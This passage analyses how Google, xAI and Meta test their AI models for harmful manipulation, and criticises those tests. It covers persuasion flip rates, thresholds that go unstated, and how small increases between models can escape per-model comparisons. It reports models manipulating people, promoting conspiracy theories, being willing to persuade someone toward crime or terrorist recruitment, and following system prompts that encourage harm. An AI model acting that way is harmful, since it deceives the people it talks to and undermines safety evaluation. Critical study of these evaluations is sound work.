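Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, reports that the model's "manipulative efficacy" was higher than that of the baseline without AI but not significantly higher than that of earlier models. The model hadn't reached the alert threshold or the critical level. Four months later, Akbulut and colleagues described the methods behind these results, using the more cautious term "persuasive efficacy".

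Google's report acknowledges both kinds of harm but says that the framework focuses on outcomes because it is about capabilities. The propensity results, which come closest to identifying manipulation, are therefore not central to deciding whether a model has reached the level. Google's internal experts chose the topics to test, focusing on areas where they thought severe harm was most plausible.

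In March 2026, the study added the propensity results and a breakdown by subject and country, and Google released the materials needed to repeat the experiments. This is far more detail than OpenAI gave about its ChangeMyView test. Gemini 3 Pro led 62–65% of opposing participants to move most of their imaginary money to the other fund, compared with 35% for the cards. Google judged that this was not close enough to severe harm to raise an alert. The judgement is plausible, since the money wasn't real and the participants had never heard of the funds. But the framework gives no figure for the alert threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether a result of 80% would have raised one.

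Comparing each model with the previous ones can also miss a gradual increase. With 500 people per group, roughly the number behind each flip rate in the table, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. Suppose each new Gemini model had a flip rate 3 points higher than the last. Google could correctly report no significant increase three times in a row while the flip rate rose by 9 points in total. Comparing every model with the same reference model would make the increase easier to see.

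Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of about 14 pages on harmful manipulation. Most of it assesses the model against the critical level, and it also covers independent external testing. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation.

Google's study also doesn't test whether Gemini would agree to persuade people to do something plainly dangerous, such as join a terrorist group. King says the company tests its safeguards on such topics separately. FAR.AI, an outside research group, measures this willingness and found that many leading models that would refuse to help with a crime would readily try to persuade someone else to commit one. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT and Claude models had improved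 on this test and Gemini had become worse. A model can therefore stay below Google's critical level and still be too willing to help a terrorist recruiter.

### How xAI and Meta treat the risk

xAI, the developer of Grok, uses the same name for the risk but a much simpler test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists "harmful manipulation" among three dual-use risks, alongside cybersecurity and weapons. The company's concern is that a model with a superhuman ability to manipulate beliefs could run large disinformation campaigns or damage society's shared understanding of what is true.

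To measure this, xAI used OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, with a version of its small model Grok 3 Mini as the target. Grok 4.20, tested before safeguards were applied, got the target to say the codeword without the target guessing it in 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 didn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did badly even on a particularly simple test.

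A word game is too weak a test to support that conclusion, because a model can evidently do poorly at slipping a codeword into a conversation and still strongly affect what people believe. Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet it was one of the models that promoted conspiracy theories effectively in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

Another result in the card may be more relevant to misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of xAI's test scenarios when the system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company gives a chatbot) encouraged harmful behaviour, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20 obeying system prompts better. The scenarios weren't specifically about persuasion, but Google DeepMind's researchers used instructions of this kind to make Gemini manipulate people.

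Meta addressed the subject at least as early as 2024. Akbulut and colleagues list its model card for Llama 3, from that year, among the developers' documents that refer to harmful manipulation or a related concept.
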